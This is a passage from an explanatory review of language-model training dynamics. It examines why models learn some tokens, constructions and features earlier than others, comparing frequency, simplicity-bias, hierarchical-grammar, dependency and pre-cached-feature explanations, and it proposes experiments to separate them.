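where $\ell_{\text{end}}$ is the final loss, $\Delta$ is the size of the drop and $\lambda$ is its sharpness. The learning time $\tau$ is the midpoint of the drop. If the loss on a token falls from 7 to 3 and passes 5 at step 20,000, its learning time is step 20,000.

On average, models learn rare tokens later than common ones, and tokens that need more context later than those that need less. The context a token needs is the shortest one that gives 90% of the model's performance with the full passage. Learning time rises steadily with this length, up to contexts of more than 256 tokens. Models first learn tokens from books, papers and general web pages, then those from mathematics and knowledge-oriented texts, and finally those from reasoning, question answering and code.

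These are separate averages, so they don't show which property causes the delay. Code could come late because it is rare in the training text, needs long contexts or is hard for other reasons.

A comparison of two constructions has the same problem. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) examined embedded questions ("I know what Ann locked") and pseudo-clefts ("What Ann locked was the cabinet"). Embedded questions are about 15 times as common as pseudo-clefts in a sample of annotated English. On one internal measure, the model's mechanism for embedded questions is close to its final strength by step 4,000, while its mechanism for pseudo-clefts is still below final strength at step 10,000.

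A correlation between how often a construction appears and when a model learns it does not show that frequency is the cause. Common constructions may also be shorter, contain more familiar words or need less context, and any of these could make them easier to learn.

Frequency also mispredicts part of the order. Pythia-1B relies on detectors for endings such as "-ists" before it relies on a general plural-noun feature. Plural nouns are far more common than nouns ending in "-ists", so on frequency alone the general feature should come first. Either the narrow detectors are easier to form or the general feature depends on them.

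### Low-order statistics first

According to the simplicity explanation, gradient descent learns low-order statistics before high-order ones. The order of a statistic is the number of tokens it relates, so it is one for word frequencies and two for bigrams. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) proposed this idea for neural networks in general and called it distributional simplicity bias.

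Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, were among the first to test it on language models. They motivate it with a Taylor series, which for a single input number $x$ with average $\mu$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[L(x)]=\sum_{k\ge 0}\frac{L^{(k)}(\mu)}{k!}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(x-\mu)^k\big]$$

The left-hand side is the average loss. On the right, $\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^k]$ is a statistic of order $k$, and the derivative $L^{(k)}(\mu)$ measures how sensitive the loss is to it. The factor $1/k!$ is 1/2 for order two but only 1/120 for order five. If an untrained network's derivatives don't grow too quickly with $k$, low-order statistics account for most of its loss, so early reductions in loss should come from learning them. For token sequences, they proved that these statistics are equivalent to n-gram frequencies. Because the argument assumes that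 the derivatives don't grow too quickly, it makes the bias plausible but doesn't prove it.

One test of this idea used artificial texts that match real text only in word frequencies or bigram frequencies. Pythia's loss on these texts reaches an early low between steps 64 and 256, sooner on the word-frequency text. The loss then rises until about step 1,000, probably because the model starts to predict structure that these texts lack. In larger models, it later falls below this early low, probably because they learn to infer the statistics from the passage itself.

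Belrose and colleagues also trained two small Pythia models with a warmup of 14,300 steps, ten times the usual length. This did not consistently change the overall shape of the curves, so the end of warmup is unlikely to cause this early sequence. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024) extends the result beyond bigrams, finding that transformers learn interactions among progressively more tokens as training proceeds.

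Simplicity and frequency are hard to separate in these experiments. A five-token sequence can never be more common than the pairs it contains, so low-order patterns in text are also the frequent ones. *Position* (2026), an essay on the study of training, suggests that models may be biased towards disproportionately frequent patterns rather than simple ones, and that the frequent patterns happen to be simple in natural data.

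Wang and colleagues trained a small transformer on an artificial task, using arithmetic expressions with ten levels of length, all equally common. The model still learned the shortest expressions first and the longest last, so the frequency of each level can't explain the order. But there are many more possible long expressions than short ones, so any particular long expression is rarer, and a model that memorised expressions would also learn the short ones first.

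### Hidden structure in artificial grammars

A theory based on artificial grammars describes how a model could get from relations between tokens to abstract categories. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, use a language whose sentences form a tree. A rule replaces the symbol at the top with lower-level symbols, further rules replace those, and the lowest level consists of tokens. This is roughly how a clause divides into phrases and phrases into words. Each level has $v$ possible symbols, and each symbol has $m$ equally likely rules. The model sees only the tokens and has to predict the last one. The argument has five steps:

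1. Tokens from the same lowest-level symbol are strongly correlated. Tokens connected only through a higher symbol are more weakly correlated, because each rule in between adds another random choice.
2. In a limited training set, unrelated tokens also seem slightly correlated by chance. This noise shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{P}$, where $P$ is the number of training sentences.
3. A correlation through a symbol at level $\ell$ stands out from the noise only when $P$ exceeds about $v\,m^{2\ell-1}$. With 32 symbols and 8 rules each, this is 256 sentences for the lowest level, about 16,000 for the next and about 1 million for the one above.
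4. The model can then group strings that have the same correlations with the last token. In English, "the keys" and "some students" both make "are" more likely than "is", so a learner could group them without any labels for number.
5. These groups take the place of tokens at the next level, where the process repeats.

In experiments, the loss of transformers fell in steps at about the predicted amounts of data. Cagnetta and Wyart also found that, at about the same amounts of data, the hidden states of convolutional networks stopped depending on which tokens expressed a hidden symbol and depended only on the symbol.

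The theory also predicts that models trained on real text, where correlations between tokens also fade with distance, can use longer contexts as the amount of training data grows. Models trained on Shakespeare and Wikipedia showed this pattern. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) have since used the decay of these correlations, and the rate at which longer contexts reduce uncertainty about the next token, to predict how quickly the loss falls with more data.

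The original grammar gives every sentence the same tree shape, so the model doesn't have to infer which words belong together. In *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026) let each symbol produce either two or three others. This creates ambiguity, much as "the complex houses" can be a noun phrase or a noun followed by a verb. They show that a learner can still infer the rules level by level from correlations with short strings, and the amounts of data their networks needed matched the theory. However, they trained the networks on labelled examples to identify the symbol at the top of the tree, not to predict the next token.

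These results explain why models might learn local structure before structure that spans a sentence. They don't explain why models would learn syntax before meaning, because the hidden symbols can stand for either, as Parley and colleagues point out. They also concern the amount of training data rather than the training step within one run, though the two increase together when a model never sees the same text twice. Cagnetta and Wyart acknowledge that they have not proved that gradient descent follows these five steps.

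### Necessary parts and earlier features

In the grammar theory, higher categories depend on lower ones. The dependency explanation extends this to features in general, but a feature that appears early is not always part of a later one. To test whether the later feature needs the early one, researchers have to prevent the early feature from forming, continue training, and check whether the later feature still forms.

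Induction heads clearly depend on another head, which records the previous token. Syntactic attention in BERT seems helpful but not strictly necessary for learning grammar, because models trained without it still performed well above chance. The "-ists" detectors in Pythia-1B could be parts of the general plural feature or could only precede it, and nobody has yet suppressed them during training to find out.

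Composite tasks usually emerge after the simpler tasks they combine, but this is weaker evidence. Liu and colleagues emphasise that these dependencies come from how they designed the tasks, and that the model may solve the tasks differently. They also describe earlier work that links two skills if training on one reduces the data needed to learn the other. Such a reduction shows that the first skill helps with the second, but not that the second requires it.

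In their account of learning times, Wang and colleagues use the rule that a model can't make a prediction until it has learned every part the prediction requires. Suppose that predicting "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" requires a plural-noun feature, which forms at step 1,000, and a way of finding the subject, which forms at step 1,800. The model could make this prediction no earlier than step 1,800. Extra examples of plural nouns would not change that unless they also helped the model find subjects sooner.

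### Features that help with later tokens

Some features do little for the next prediction. In "The keys to the cabinet are", knowing that "keys" is plural hardly helps predict "to", but it matters for "are" three tokens later. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, asked how models learn such features. They divide the gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, into three parts:

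$$\nabla L=\nabla L_{\text{direct}}+\nabla L_{\text{pre-cached}}+\nabla L_{\text{shared}}$$

For the hidden state at "keys", the direct part comes from the prediction of "to". The pre-cached part comes from later predictions, such as "are", that draw on this hidden state through attention. The shared part comes from predictions that don't use this hidden state but still affect it, because the model applies the same weights at every position. In the sentence "The keys are", for example, the grammatical number of "keys" helps predict the next token, and weights learned there will also mark "keys" as plural in the longer sentence.

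Myopic training removes the pre-cached part so that its importance can be measured. The model can still attend to earlier tokens, but errors in later predictions no longer change how it processes those tokens. In one artificial task, a two-layer model had to find which tokens most often followed "A" in a random sequence. To do this, the model must mark each token that comes after an "A", although the mark doesn't help predict the next random token. Models with myopic training could not learn the task, so the mark is necessary and develops only because it is used later.

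Simple syntax, by contrast, seems to emerge mainly because it helps predict the next token, which could be one reason it appears early. Rofin and colleagues trained very small models on simple children's stories, with and without the pre-cached part. Training without it raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, but probes recovered parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well from both kinds of model.

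One feature, which tracks how far into the original story a passage starts, did depend on later predictions. The pre-cached part began to affect it only after a transition during training. This suggests that features whose benefits come at later positions could emerge later in training, since the model must first learn to use them there. However, the evidence comes from one feature in a very small model, and the probes tested labels for each word, not whether the model carries a subject's number across a phrase.

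Rofin and colleagues could not repeat this analysis on Gemma 2, a much larger model, because they would have had to retrain it. Instead, they removed features from the finished model and compared the effects on the next token and on later ones. Features with an unusually high or low ratio of later to immediate effects often concerned code or other formal text. Because this test used only the finished model, it does not show when the features formed.

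### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The explanations predict different results from the same intervention:

| Intervention | If frequency matters | If simplicity matters | If dependency matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a construction more common | It emerges earlier | It still follows simpler constructions that are equally common | It emerges earlier only once its parts exist |
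| Make two constructions equally common and useful | They emerge together | The simpler one emerges first | The one whose parts form first emerges first |
| Teach a part in advance | Little changes | Little changes | The construction that needs it emerges earlier |

Myopic training tests the remaining explanation, because it should prevent or weaken only the features whose main benefit comes later.

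There is good evidence that frequency has a causal effect on when a model learns something. Wang and colleagues resumed training on their arithmetic task from three checkpoints, drawing more examples from a group the model had not yet learned. Raising this group's share by 10 percentage points made the model reach their target 2.3 to 5.6 times as fast, with the largest gain at the latest checkpoint. The drops in loss came earlier but were no steeper. In real text, favouring passages with many tokens due to be learned soon made the validation loss fall 11% faster. Neither experiment shows that frequency alone determines the original order.

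Frequency also affects which facts a model learns, though less predictably. *Rewriting History* (2025) reports that adding documents about a fact generally promotes learning it and removing them generally suppresses it, but neither change guarantees that result.

A model's grammatical preferences can also depend on which form becomes more common. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) gave a trained GPT-2 model further training on verbs that favour the pattern "gave the keys to Ann" over "gave Ann the keys". Tripling the frequency of the usual form and tripling that of the unusual form did not have equal and opposite effects, so the model was not simply tracking how often each form occurs. Because GPT-2 had already learned these patterns, the experiment shows how frequency changes existing preferences, not when a model first learns them.

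The order of the training text seems to matter less. GPT-2 models trained on the same text in different shuffled orders learned tokens at similar times. But shuffling spreads every kind of text evenly over training, so these runs can't show what would happen if a model were trained on only simple sentences first.

Changing the earliest training text tests more directly whether a model needs particular structures before it can learn grammar. In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained models on sequences of interleaved brackets for 500 steps before ordinary pretraining. Earlier researchers had argued that matching brackets teaches models hierarchical structure, which then helps with grammar.

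The results don't support that argument. Across three model sizes and four training mixtures, BLiMP accuracy rose in 9 of 12 comparisons, but only one gain was larger than its variation between checkpoints. In all 12 comparisons, the models got better at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in a text, and seven of these gains were larger than their variation between checkpoints. Sequences generated by a cellular automaton, which repeatedly updates cells from their neighbours and has no formal grammar, helped about as much as brackets on general benchmarks. The brackets therefore probably taught the models to retrieve earlier tokens rather than giving them a general basis for syntax.

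This doesn't rule out an earlier start for grammar. Yamaguchi and colleagues averaged scores from steps 5,000 to 10,000, and each step used about as many tokens as a step in Pythia. Pythia can already handle agreement across a short phrase by step 2,000, so a brief early advantage would not appear in these averages.

A better test would add two artificial constructions to ordinary text, one simple and one complex, and vary their frequencies independently. Some runs would first teach the model a supposed part of the complex construction. Small models learn basic agreement from less than 100 million tokens, so researchers could repeat this experiment with many seeds, but testing world knowledge this way would be much harder because it takes far more training. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes, controlled changes to the training data would give the strongest causal evidence, but their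 cost makes them rare at realistic scales.
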